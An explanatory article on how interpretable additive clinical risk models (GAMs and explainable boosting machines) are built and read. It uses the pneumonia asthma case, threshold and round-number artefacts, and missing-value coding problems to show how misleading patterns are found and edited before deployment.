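# Finding and removing misleading patterns in interpretable clinical risk models before deployment

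## How an additive risk model works and how it learns a misleading pattern

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and past illnesses, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death or readmission to hospital. Developers fit these models to the records of earlier patients, and clinicians use the output to help decide whom to admit, monitor or send home. Many of the more accurate models, including neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that no one can follow by inspection. A model is intelligible if a person can read all of its workings directly, without a separate explanation method. One example is the generalized additive model (GAM), which makes a prediction by adding up one learned function per feature, each of which a person can view as a curve.

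Reading the curves matters because a model can predict well on new patients and still rely on a spurious pattern. A spurious pattern is an association that will not hold, or will mislead, in the intended use, even if it is true of the training data. In an additive model, someone who spots such a pattern can redraw or delete the curve that contains it. The usual example comes from a study of pneumonia in the 1990s.

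### The pneumonia project

Treating pneumonia costs far more in hospital than at home, and many patients would do well at home. In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh worked with machine-learning researchers from Carnegie Mellon to try to predict which ones. They tried methods ranging from logistic regression to neural networks on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

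One method was a rule learner, a program that searched for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, then the risk is low". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that it learned a stranger rule from one of the project's datasets, that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

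The team took the rule to its physicians, who thought it over and judged it "probably" a true pattern, as Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they admit these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. This early and aggressive care brings their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Epidemiologists call this confounding by treatment, where a risk factor looks protective because the patients who had it received more or earlier care. The explanation is very plausible, but it came from clinical judgement, and the published accounts give no figures on how soon patients with asthma reached intensive care or how they fared there.

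The asthma pattern could have led a model to send asthmatics home, but the team worried more about the neural network, their most accurate model. Since the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the network almost certainly had too, and the team could have repaired that, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. But they had found the problem only because someone could read the rules, and the network might have learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive unusually aggressive care. The team set the network aside and used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but made it visible in a single weight.

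This caution probably lost the team less accuracy than the usual figures suggest. Those figures are AUCs on one dataset, 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, where the AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. They match the ones in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which concern a different set of 2,287 patients and a broader outcome: death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 800 patients but only 0.77 when trained on the full 1,601, a drop that the researchers thought might come from how they selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.85. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the differences between models were smaller. *An evaluation of machine-learning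 methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods by the share of predicted survivors who in fact died, and all eight came within one percentage point of each other.

### A sum of curves

Logistic regression is readable because it gives each feature one weight. That is also its weakness: each extra year of age must add the same amount of risk, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A GAM replaces the weight with a curve, and it can take in a limited number of pairs of features as well:

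$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $p$. Each $x_j$ is the value of one feature, and $f_j$ is its shape function, the learned curve that shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from predicted risk. Each $f_{ij}$ is an interaction term, which depends on two features together and which a person can view as a heat map. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the overall level. Each shape function or interaction term counts as one term of the model. Caruana and colleagues call a GAM with pairs a GA2M. The later name is explainable boosting machine (EBM), which refers to a GAM whose functions consist of many small boosted trees and which can include pairs but doesn't have to.

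The function $g$ sets the scale on which the contributions are added. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions can fall outside that range. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ is therefore the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper or lower limit. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a total score $s$ back to a probability.

| Total score (log-odds) | Probability |
|---|---|
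| −5 | 0.7% |
| −4 | 1.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −2.2 | 10% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |

A score of zero is therefore a very bad prognosis for a pneumonia patient. About one in ten of these patients died, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2, and most patients start from that score.

In the 2015 pneumonia model, the age curve contributes about −0.27 for anyone under 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the constant is −2.2 and a patient's other terms sum to zero, a 45-year-old has a predicted risk of 8% and an 86-year-old has one of 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds roughly one point, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 ($e$). This raises the younger patient's risk from 8% to 19% and the older patient's from 14% to 30%. A given curve height therefore always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but its effect in percentage points depends on the patient's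 other terms.

Adding 0.3 to the whole age curve and subtracting 0.3 from $\beta_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the equation alone does not fix the height of each curve. The training software fixes it by subtracting each curve's average over the training patients, so that every term averages zero, and adding that average to $\beta_0$. After this centring, points above the zero line raise a patient's score relative to the average patient, and points below it lower the score. The zero line does not mark "no disease". If a tenth of patients had asthma and the gap between having it and not having it were −0.5, centring would put asthmatics at −0.45 and everyone else at +0.05. A reader would learn nothing new about people without asthma from that small positive value.

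Centring also makes the terms modular. Caruana and colleagues point out that one can delete a term without biasing the predictions, and that a model with no terms would give every patient the base rate. Strictly, this holds only for the average score. The conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear, so removing a strong term can slightly shift the average predicted probability.

Pairwise terms bring back the same ambiguity, because an effect of age can sit in the age curve or in the heat map of age and cancer. Caruana (2017) gives a toy example in the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. If the truth is $y = 10x$ and the model has the form $ax + bx$, then $a = 10$ and $b = 0$ fit perfectly, but so do 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. EBMs resolve the ambiguity with a step called purification, which Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretable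 Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*. It moves everything that a single feature can account for into that feature's own curve and leaves in the heat map only what depends on both features. Without purification, a reader could not trust a harmless-looking curve, because part of the feature's effect might be in a heat map.

### How training builds the curves

To train an EBM, the software first sorts the values of each continuous feature into narrow ranges, or bins, typically with similar numbers of patients in each. It then treats all the values in a bin alike, so each shape function is a lookup table with one number per bin. This also makes the function easy to edit by hand later.

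All the curves start flat at zero, so at first the model predicts the base rate for every patient. The software then computes each patient's residual, the outcome minus the predicted probability. With a death rate of 10.86%, a patient who died starts with a residual of about +0.89 and a survivor with about −0.11. Next, the software fits a very small decision tree to these residuals using only age. In effect, the tree splits age into a few ranges and identifies those in which patients died more often than predicted. The software adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the age curve, recomputes the residuals and repeats the process with the next feature, cycling through all the features for many rounds. Each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for age add up to a single function of age. Taking small steps and rotating through the features keeps the software from attributing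 the effect shared by correlated features entirely to whichever comes first.

The model learns the asthma pattern when the rotation reaches asthma. Patients who have it have died less often than the rest of the model predicts, so their residuals average below zero and the tree lowers their value. Because the procedure works on outcomes alone, it cannot distinguish a mild disease from a dangerous one that doctors treat well.

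The software repeats the whole fit on many random resamples of the patients and averages the resulting curves, a technique called bagging. Averaging smooths out some of the random variation in a single fit, and the spread between the fits gives error bars for each part of a curve. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging on the pneumonia data and drew the bars at one standard deviation. They call these pseudo-error bars because bagging tends to understate the true uncertainty.

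The software fits pairs of features last, after the single-feature curves. It ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining residual each could explain, then fits small two-feature trees for the best ones. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs. The model included ten, a number chosen by cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients left out of the fit. One of the ten was age with cancer. Risk rises with age, as expected, in patients without cancer, but in patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest and then declines. Adding one age curve to one cancer value could not reproduce this difference. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern in cancer patients to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

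These curves are jagged because they are built from trees. Statisticians have traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth by construction, and Caruana and colleagues tried those too. The spline curves captured the broad trends but lost detail, and accuracy fell towards that of logistic regression. However, a tree can fit a chance pattern in the sample as well as it fits a real step in risk.

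### The 2015 model

For the refit, Caruana and colleagues reused the data on 14,199 hospital patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They kept the 1990s split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.843, random forests 0.846 and the boosting method LogitBoost 0.849. The GAM reached 0.854, and the GAM with ten pairwise interactions reached 0.858.

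These gaps are small. The test set held 451 deaths, so each figure has a sampling error of about 0.01. Comparisons on the same patients are somewhat more precise, but a single split cannot establish that the additive model is the best of the five. It does support the claim that using a readable model caused no measurable loss of performance here. The comparison includes no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them level with the new model or slightly above it.

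The asthma pattern was there again, this time as a plain downward step in the second graph. That counts for something, because neither the 1995 paper on the rule learner nor the 1997 comparison of methods prints the asthma rule, and without the refit the story would rest on recollection. Two further terms had the same look: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and said that both terms would need removal or editing if further investigation bore this out. (In his 2017 talks Caruana names heart disease in place of chronic lung disease.)

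The chest pain term deserves more suspicion than it has received, because its label may be misleading. The list of variables that Cooper and colleagues published in 1997 for the same patients doesn't include "history of chest pain". In its place is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If these are the same variable, as they appear to be, the term describes a symptom of the current illness, so the explanation that patients with a long-standing condition are quick to see a doctor fits it badly. The pain may instead bring people in early, or it may accompany a milder form of the disease.

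### Three kinds of misleading pattern

The asthma term is the famous example, but the same model contained other patterns that mislead for different reasons and need different remedies.

Some misleading patterns are artefacts of how the data were coded or measured. The heart rate curve is the clearest example. It is high for very slow and very fast hearts and flat from about 40 to 120 beats a minute. No patients in the data have a heart rate in that flat range, even though the curve looks sensible there. The company that compiled the records stored a zero both for a normal result and for a result missing from the chart, and 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero. The flat stretch is therefore no evidence about normal heart rates, and a hospital that entered real readings of 75 would be using a part of the curve that is not based on any patient's data. Collecting more records under the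 same scheme would not help, so one has to find out how the values were recorded.

Other patterns are noise where data are sparse. The age curve drops above 100, which Caruana summarizes in his slides as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95". Very few patients in the data were older than 95, and the error bars there are wide enough that the true curve could be flat. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, though they acknowledge that people who reach 105 may be unusually robust. More data, a smoother curve, or a rule that predicted risk cannot fall with age would help.

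Other associations are true but mislead for the decision at hand, as the asthma term does. The records are correct, there are enough patients, and asthmatics in this population did die less often. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths and set money aside. It should keep the asthma term, because its customers will go on receiving the care that lowered their risk. A hospital deciding whom to send home should not, because its decision would take that care away, and the records cannot show how asthmatics fare without it. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated the assumption that fails here. All their patients were in hospital, so to use the model for admissions they had to assume that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home.

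Patterns of this last kind are the hardest to catch with the usual checks. Patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma term improves predictions on the test set, and deleting it may well lower the AUC. Narrow error bars don't rule out the problem either, because they show only that the association is stable. Spotting the pattern requires someone who knows both that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and how the hospital plans to use the score.

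The cause of a jump in a risk curve can be hard to identify. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump reflects retirement and the changes in insurance and habits that came with it. If so, the jump is real but may not appear in a country or decade with different arrangements. The jump at 86 could be noise, since the error bars widen there. It could also occur because doctors, knowingly or not, treat patients over 85 less aggressively. This would be the reverse of the asthma problem, since these patients would appear to be at higher risk because they received less treatment. Caruana and colleagues suggest refitting the model on another sample. If the jump disappeared, it was probably noise, but if it persisted, it would still be unclear whether less aggressive treatment was the cause.

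## Reading the curves for signs of an artefact

The fitting algorithm and the way the curve is drawn both affect whether anyone notices a jump like the one at age 67.

### What belongs on the page

Plotting software by default stretches every curve to fill its frame, so a trivial term can look as steep as an important one. Caruana and colleagues avoided this by drawing all their pneumonia curves on one vertical scale. Their 2015 paper also describes a second model, trained on 195,901 patients of a large hospital to predict readmission within 30 days. The pneumonia model's score rises by about 0.6 between the ages of 50 and 86, which nearly doubles the odds of death, while old age adds at most 0.03 to the readmission model's score, raising the odds of readmission by about 3%. The paper enlarges these two age curves on separate axes, one spanning about eight times the range of the other, so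 a reader who skips the numbers on the axes could think age had an equally strong effect in both models.

A common scale also hides small changes in a curve. The readmission curve starts at −0.04 for newborns and rises above zero between three and fifteen months, but this is visible only in an enlarged plot. The pattern arises partly because babies born in the hospital count as discharged patients, and hospitals don't send sick newborns home. A reviewer therefore needs to see each curve both on the common scale, to judge its weight, and enlarged, to see its shape.

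The error bars come from bagging, so their accuracy depends on the number of resamples. InterpretML, an open-source package for training EBMs, uses 16 by default (InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*), but InterpretML's *What the FAQ* recommends 25 or more. With 16 resamples, the estimated standard deviation is off by roughly 18%, and with 100 by roughly 7%. The page should also define the bars, since many later studies draw 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide as the bars on the pneumonia curves.

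In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual error bars as only heuristically justified. They change the training so that each new tree enters a running average instead of a sum, and prove that the height of each curve then follows a normal distribution in large samples. This gives a proper confidence interval for every curve. However, the proof assumes a numerical outcome with constant noise and true curves of limited slope. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, and risk can jump at a treatment threshold, so the guarantee is weakest for mortality models with such jumps, where someone looking for artefacts most needs it.

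Each curve should have a histogram of patients beneath it, because a line across an empty range looks the same as one across thousands of records. The flat stretch of the pneumonia heart rate curve, for example, covers no patients. A histogram that separates patients with the outcome from those without is better still, because risk is hard to estimate from a range with many patients but only two deaths. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) shows both groups beneath the curves of an EBM from the University Hospital of Tübingen, Germany, that predicts heart muscle damage after non-cardiac surgery.

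The horizontal axis should show the unit in which staff recorded the value, because people choose round thresholds in the units they use. In the pneumonia model, risk is greatly elevated above 40.5°C, which is about 105°F, and American hospitals often chart temperature in Fahrenheit. The round number may be a coincidence, but a reader who sees only Celsius would miss it. The label should also include when and how staff took the measurement. Sailer and colleagues summarized laboratory tests in each of two periods before surgery by their mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and change, so a single test can produce ten curves with different meanings.

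Finally, the page has to show the code for missing values. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is as ambiguous as a zero for heart rate. Predicted risk is low at zero, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. Current software can hide patients with missing values. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* reproduces a warning that the package's graphs do not display missing values, so users must either code them as an extreme number such as −1000 or check the model's values by hand. Sailer and colleagues coded missing values as −999.

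### What splines and trees can show

A spline consists of smooth pieces joined end to end, and the fitting procedure penalizes sharp bends. A sudden step in risk needs a very sharp bend, so the spline replaces the step with a gentle slope and distorts the curve on both sides. A tree can split at any bin edge and can fit a steep step as easily as a shallow one.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of fitting GAMs on ten datasets. The average AUCs of four of the methods, including EBMs and splines, differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. On the pneumonia data, the EBM reached 0.853 and the spline 0.852. This weakens the earlier finding that splines lose accuracy on those data. The difference may come from the spline software, since Chang and colleagues tried several versions before choosing one.

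The curves differed far more than the AUCs. Chang and colleagues' datasets included 24,508 intensive-care stays from the public MIMIC-II collection. On these, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg, while the spline was smooth at all three points. Chang and colleagues think the dips mark treatment thresholds. In their explanation, risk rises with blood pressure until doctors treat more aggressively, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below it.

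Another experiment in the same paper weakens that explanation. Chang and colleagues kept the patients' features but replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth spline model, so the simulated risk had no thresholds. The tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Patterns resembling two of the three marks can therefore appear without any treatment effect, perhaps because staff round their readings or because few patients have pressures that high.

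The experiment also measured how closely each method recovered the known curves, on a scale from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 100 for the best. It used each method's lowest score across five kinds of generated outcome. EBMs averaged 38 and splines 35. The EBM was far ahead with the pneumonia features (40 against 4), but the spline did better with MIMIC-II (73 against 61). So trees are not more accurate than splines in general, though they miss fewer real jumps and produce more false ones. This makes them better for finding artefacts, because a reader can investigate a false jump but can't see a real one that a spline has smoothed away.

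Splines can also mislead in regions without data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports spline terms with steep slopes and sharp bends in such regions, and notes that two-feature terms in particular cover large areas without data.

### Bins and training settings

Every EBM curve has one value per bin, which makes it a step function, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out. Small steps are therefore normal, and the curve cannot show anything narrower than a bin.

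Wide bins can hide jumps in a curve, as the pneumonia project shows. For models that could not handle continuous features, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges, including 64–68 and 84–88. The jumps at 67 and 86 fall inside those two ranges, so a model that used them could not have shown either jump. When Caruana and colleagues tried the experts' ranges in their own model, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

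Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a curve noisy because each holds few patients. If the 9,847 patients in the pneumonia training set were spread evenly over 255 bins, each bin would hold about 39 patients, about four of whom died. An estimate from one bin alone would have a standard error of about 0.5 in log-odds, nearly as large as the whole effect of age. With 32 bins, the standard error would be about 0.18. Real curves are steadier than this because trees pool neighbouring bins and bagging averages many fits, but a fine grid can still produce meaningless wiggles on small datasets. InterpretML now allows 1,024 bins per feature by default, and its FAQ suggests fewer for small datasets if the graphs look unstable. The default for interaction terms is 64, and InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives training time as the reason. With so few bins, a heat map may hide a narrow artefact that is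 visible in a curve.

The greedy ratio is another setting that affects which curve an effect appears in. Older versions of the package rotated strictly through the features. Since February 2024, the default has also included greedy steps, which update whichever feature reduces the error most, and the developers warn that this may change the graphs. Chang and colleagues had earlier tested an entirely greedy EBM on criminal-justice records. It showed little or no effect of race where the rotating version showed a clear one, although the overall loss differed by less than 0.5%. In a pneumonia model, greedy training could similarly flatten the asthma curve and shift its effect into correlated features. The current default may do this less because it mixes the two kinds of step. A simple check is to set the greedy ratio to zero, which restores the strict rotation, and compare the two sets of curves.

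### A risk that runs the wrong way

The plainest warning sign is a curve whose direction contradicts medical knowledge. The usual cause is confounding by treatment. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) refitted the pneumonia data and measured the three reversals in it. The odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. The asthma effect is about −0.22 in log-odds, which would cancel the risk that the 2015 model adds between the ages of 70 and 82. They also found the reversals with other kinds of model, which rules out a quirk of boosted trees, but chest pain, which has the largest effect, could still be a mislabelled symptom.

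A curve can also reverse because patients with extreme values differ from the rest. In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many people with so many visits come in for dialysis once or twice a week, so doctors already see them regularly. The curve is correct for these patients, and would mislead only if someone concluded that sending other patients to more appointments would also lower their risk.

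### Jumps at round numbers and policy ages

There is no biological reason for patients to become suddenly sicker at a round number, but rules made by people often change there. Caruana warns in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects".

The pneumonia age curve fits this only loosely, since neither of its small jumps, at 67 and 86, falls on a round number. If retirement at about 65 explains the first jump, the two-year delay still needs explaining. The error bars there are fairly tight, so the jump may well be real even if that explanation is wrong. The curve levels off just after the second jump, which surprised Caruana and colleagues because risk should keep rising after 85. They suggest that treatment may work equally well at those ages, that other illnesses may be the likelier cause of death,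 or that the model failed to learn the rise. A plateau like this is easy to overlook because it has no abrupt change.

An age rule can also shape a curve by affecting which patients are in the data. At Tübingen, only 9,824 of 296,928 surgical admissions had the blood test that defines heart damage. Guidelines require the test for low-risk operations if the patient is 65 or older, or has a relevant heart or vascular condition. Among patients in the data who had low-risk operations, a 64-year-old is therefore likely to be sicker than a 66-year-old, and predicted risk could drop at 65 for that reason alone. Sailer and colleagues report no such drop, but a reader who knows the rule would check for one.

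Lengerich and colleagues have made the most systematic search for such marks, in work that first circulated as *Death by Round Numbers* (2022). Besides the pneumonia records, they used three successive releases of MIMIC, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They trained EBMs with 100 resamples and tested the steps in each curve. The test replaces a step with a straight line between the neighbouring points and compares how well the two versions fit the data:

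$$T_d = \ell(f_r \mid X, Y) - \ell(\tilde{f}_r \mid X, Y)$$

Here $f_r$ is the learned curve, $\tilde{f}_r$ is the copy with the step straightened, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed outcomes more probable. A large positive $T_d$ favours a real jump, and the resamples give a confidence interval. The article's description of the test gives no cut-off or false-alarm rate. If both likelihoods come from the training patients, the test is biased towards finding a jump, because the software fitted the step to those patients and never fitted the line.

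In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues report an abrupt rise in risk when systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. Risk also climbs rapidly as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then stays level up to 80. The break at 40 is sharper in men than in women, which they take as a sign that doctors kept to the threshold more strictly for men. They offer no treatment records to support this.

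In the oldest of the three MIMIC releases, risk jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps are smoothed out in the later releases, while a jump at 80 remains in all three. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the smoothing to better clinical practice. A biological effect is unlikely to fade within a few decades, so the change suggests a human cause. But the newest release has three times as many patients as the oldest, and a larger sample would also smooth out chance jumps.

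### Hills and dips where treatment starts

A dip inside a rising curve may mark the point where doctors begin to treat. Suppose the risk of death without treatment climbs steadily with some blood value, while the risk with treatment is the same at every value. The best place to start treating is where the two lines cross. If doctors start there, the observed risk climbs to the crossing and then levels off. If they wait for a higher, round number, the observed risk climbs past the crossing and drops suddenly at that number. If they follow that number only loosely, the drop is spread over a range of values and the curve shows a hill.

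Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this scenario, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence, and sorted the resulting artefacts into jumps and changes of direction. Their model also implies that a well-placed threshold leaves only a bend in the curve, so treatment can lower risk for a whole range of patients without producing a jump or a dip for a reader to notice.

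To find hills automatically, their program marks each stretch of a curve as rising or falling and looks for places where the direction changes. It ignores valleys because a valley usually marks the healthy range. The pneumonia curve for creatinine, another measure of kidney function, has a valley at 1 mg/dL, where healthy people are, and a hill at 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in two common intensive-care scores. The rule is useful but misses some artefacts. Filling in missing values with the mean can create a narrow valley, and a yes-or-no feature such as asthma has neither hills nor valleys.

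Sodium is the best-supported case. In all three MIMIC releases, predicted risk is low in the healthy range of 135–145 mEq/L and rises on either side of it. Risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than those at 145. The newest release also records treatments, and the use of water and electrolyte replacement increases at around 150. Chang and colleagues had only the shape of the curve to help them interpret the blood pressure dips at 175, 200 and 225.

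Creatinine is harder to interpret. In the newest release, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, increases at 3 and again at 6. The increase at 6 fits the fall in risk, but the increase at 3 coincides with the start of the peak, where an effective treatment should have lowered risk. Patients with very high creatinine may also include many people on long-term dialysis, whose kidneys failed years ago and who may be less acutely ill. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to determine the cause.

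### Odd shapes where patients are few

A fall at the end of a curve usually means that the data include few or no patients at those values, as with the pneumonia risk that drops after age 100. Sparse data may also affect a curve that rises at the end. Sailer and colleagues report that predicted risk is high when haemoglobin is low, as expected in anaemia, but also rises slightly when haemoglobin is very high, which they suggest may be due to sparse data.

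Another possible explanation is how they prepared the data. They clipped all values above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile, so the last point on the curve may represent 2.5% of the measured patients, with moderately and extremely high readings mixed together. The histogram can be used to distinguish these explanations, because clipping leaves a tall bar at the end, while sparse data leaves a short one.

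Noise can also appear in the middle of a curve. Caruana shows a model trained with added random noise to protect patients' privacy, and asks whether a value of 80 can be less risky than both 77 and 82. A reversal that narrow, with no rule or treatment threshold nearby, is more likely to be noise than a real medical effect.

Few reports so far describe artefacts that clinicians found by reading curves, though one from Münster concerns a clotting test. Other teams try to keep artefacts out of the model. *Serum Uric Acid as a Biomarker for Incident Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a cohort study from Qatar, left the calendar year out of its EBM to avoid artefacts of calendar time. Caruana instead recommends keeping suspect features in the first model, letting it become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards. This makes sense for inspection because, without a curve for the year, a trend over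 time can still enter through features that changed along with it, such as the use of particular drugs, where it will be harder to recognize.

### A reading procedure

Caruana and colleagues list five possible explanations for a detail like the jump at 67: overfitting, correlation with other features, interaction with them, the influence of something nobody measured, or a real phenomenon. A single curve can't separate these, so a first reading should produce a list of suspicions and no repairs. InterpretML recommends doing it on a model with default settings, before any tuning. The work can go in this order:

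1. Before opening the graphs, write down the expected direction of each feature. List the thresholds in force when the hospital collected the data, including treatment guidelines, severity scores, insurance ages and rules about who gets tested.
2. Read the single-feature curves before the heat maps. With up to about 50 terms, Caruana and colleagues advise keeping the groupings that clinicians know, such as history, examination and laboratory results. With more, they sort by importance, using measures such as the loss of AUC without the term or its largest contribution to any one patient. The second measure is safer here, because a term that endangers a few patients may hardly move the AUC.
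3. For each oddity, record where it starts and ends, its height in log-odds, the error bars, and the number of patients and outcomes in that range. Add the suspected cause and at least one rival explanation. Note the software version, the number of bins and the number of resamples, so that someone else can reproduce the curve.
4. Flag every reversed direction, however narrow its error bars. Flag any jump, hill or dip that is larger than its error bars or lies at a listed threshold, and any range without patients that the model will meet in use. A wiggle that lies within its error bars and has no threshold nearby can stay in the notes.

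## Artefacts left by missing and imputed values

Many of the oddities on such a list come from missing values. Doctors order tests when something worries them, so a missing result is itself information about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They found that ordering the test was associated with survival, whatever the result, for 233 of the tests. They also found that the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

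*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,039 stays on general wards in a South Korean hospital. Lactate and blood pH were missing for more than 80% of the patients who stayed stable, but for only about 7% of those who died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly. Excluding patients with incomplete records therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients are sicker.

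### Three ways for a value to be missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what determines whether they are missing. Let $R = 1$ if staff recorded a value and $R = 0$ if they did not, and let $x_{obs}$ and $x_{mis}$ be the recorded and missing parts of the patient's data.

- Values are missing completely at random if $P(R=1)$ is the same for every patient, as when a laboratory drops the occasional tube.
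- They are missing at random if the probability depends only on $x_{obs}$. An example is a doctor who skips the urea test whenever the charted temperature is normal.
- They are missing not at random if it also depends on $x_{mis}$ or on something else that nobody recorded. A doctor who looks at a patient, judges the breathing to be fine and orders no blood gas test creates a gap of this kind.

The names are misleading, since values "missing at random" can still be missing in a strong pattern. Developers also can't tell from the records whether values are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to check. The classification can change between training and use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, point out that gaps related to the outcome may count as missing at random for the developers, who know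 which patients died, but not for a doctor making a prediction.

### A heart rate curve that can be edited

In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) refitted a model to the pneumonia data and measured how the gap in the heart rate data affects predictions. The model gives its lowest heart rate score, −0.04, to the 91% of patients whose heart rate is recorded as 0, most of whom presumably had a normal heart rate. It adds 0.22 for heart rates between 38 and 125 beats a minute, where there are no data.

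The only heart rates on record are dangerously slow or fast, so predicted risk is high on both sides of the gap where normal rates would be. With no patients in the gap to lower the curve, the trees carry the high risk across it. Chen and colleagues expect random forests and neural networks to behave similarly, though a Bayesian model with a strong prior might predict a lower risk there. With a constant of −2.2 and all other terms at zero, a patient with a normal pulse has a predicted risk of 9.6% if the hospital codes the pulse as 0, and 12.1% if a nurse enters the true value of 75.

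The score of −0.04 is also misleadingly small. Because scores are centred to average zero across patients, a group containing 91% of patients must score close to zero. The remaining 9% must average about +0.40, so the gap between the two groups is about 0.44.

Chen and colleagues repaired the curve by replacing the stretch from 38 to 125 with a flat line at about the level of the zero-coded patients. No training patient has a recorded heart rate in that range, so the edit changes none of their predictions. They say that spreading the missing heart rates evenly over the range and retraining would give a similar curve. Both methods assume that risk is constant across the range. The flat line gives a pulse of 120 the same low score as a pulse of 70, and the zero-coded patients include some whose results were missing from the chart as well as those with normal rates. If the hospital will always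 code normal rates as 0, the model needs no repair, because no patient will have a value in the empty range.

### A blood-oxygen curve that can't

The other case comes from an EBM that predicts death in the MIMIC-II intensive-care data. One of its features is the P/F ratio, the oxygen pressure in the patient's arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means the lungs are working badly. Predicted risk falls as the ratio rises, as it should, but it also has a deep, narrow dip at about 323.

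Chen and colleagues trace the dip to how clinicians check blood oxygen. They pinch a fingertip, and if the colour returns quickly, they assume that the patient's oxygen is good and don't measure the ratio. As a result, 60% of patients have no reading, and the dataset fills the gap with 323.6, the mean of the other 40%. The model correctly learns that the unmeasured patients are at low risk, but it assigns that low risk to a value found in sicker patients.

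No edit can fix this, because a shape function has only one value per bin. If the dip stays, a patient who really has a ratio of 323 gets the low score of the untested patients. If someone fills the dip in, 60% of patients get a score that is too high. The heart rate curve was repairable because the patients without a reading had a bin to themselves. (In their closing discussion Chen and colleagues mention values near the mean as an example of a small edit, which is hard to square with this argument.)

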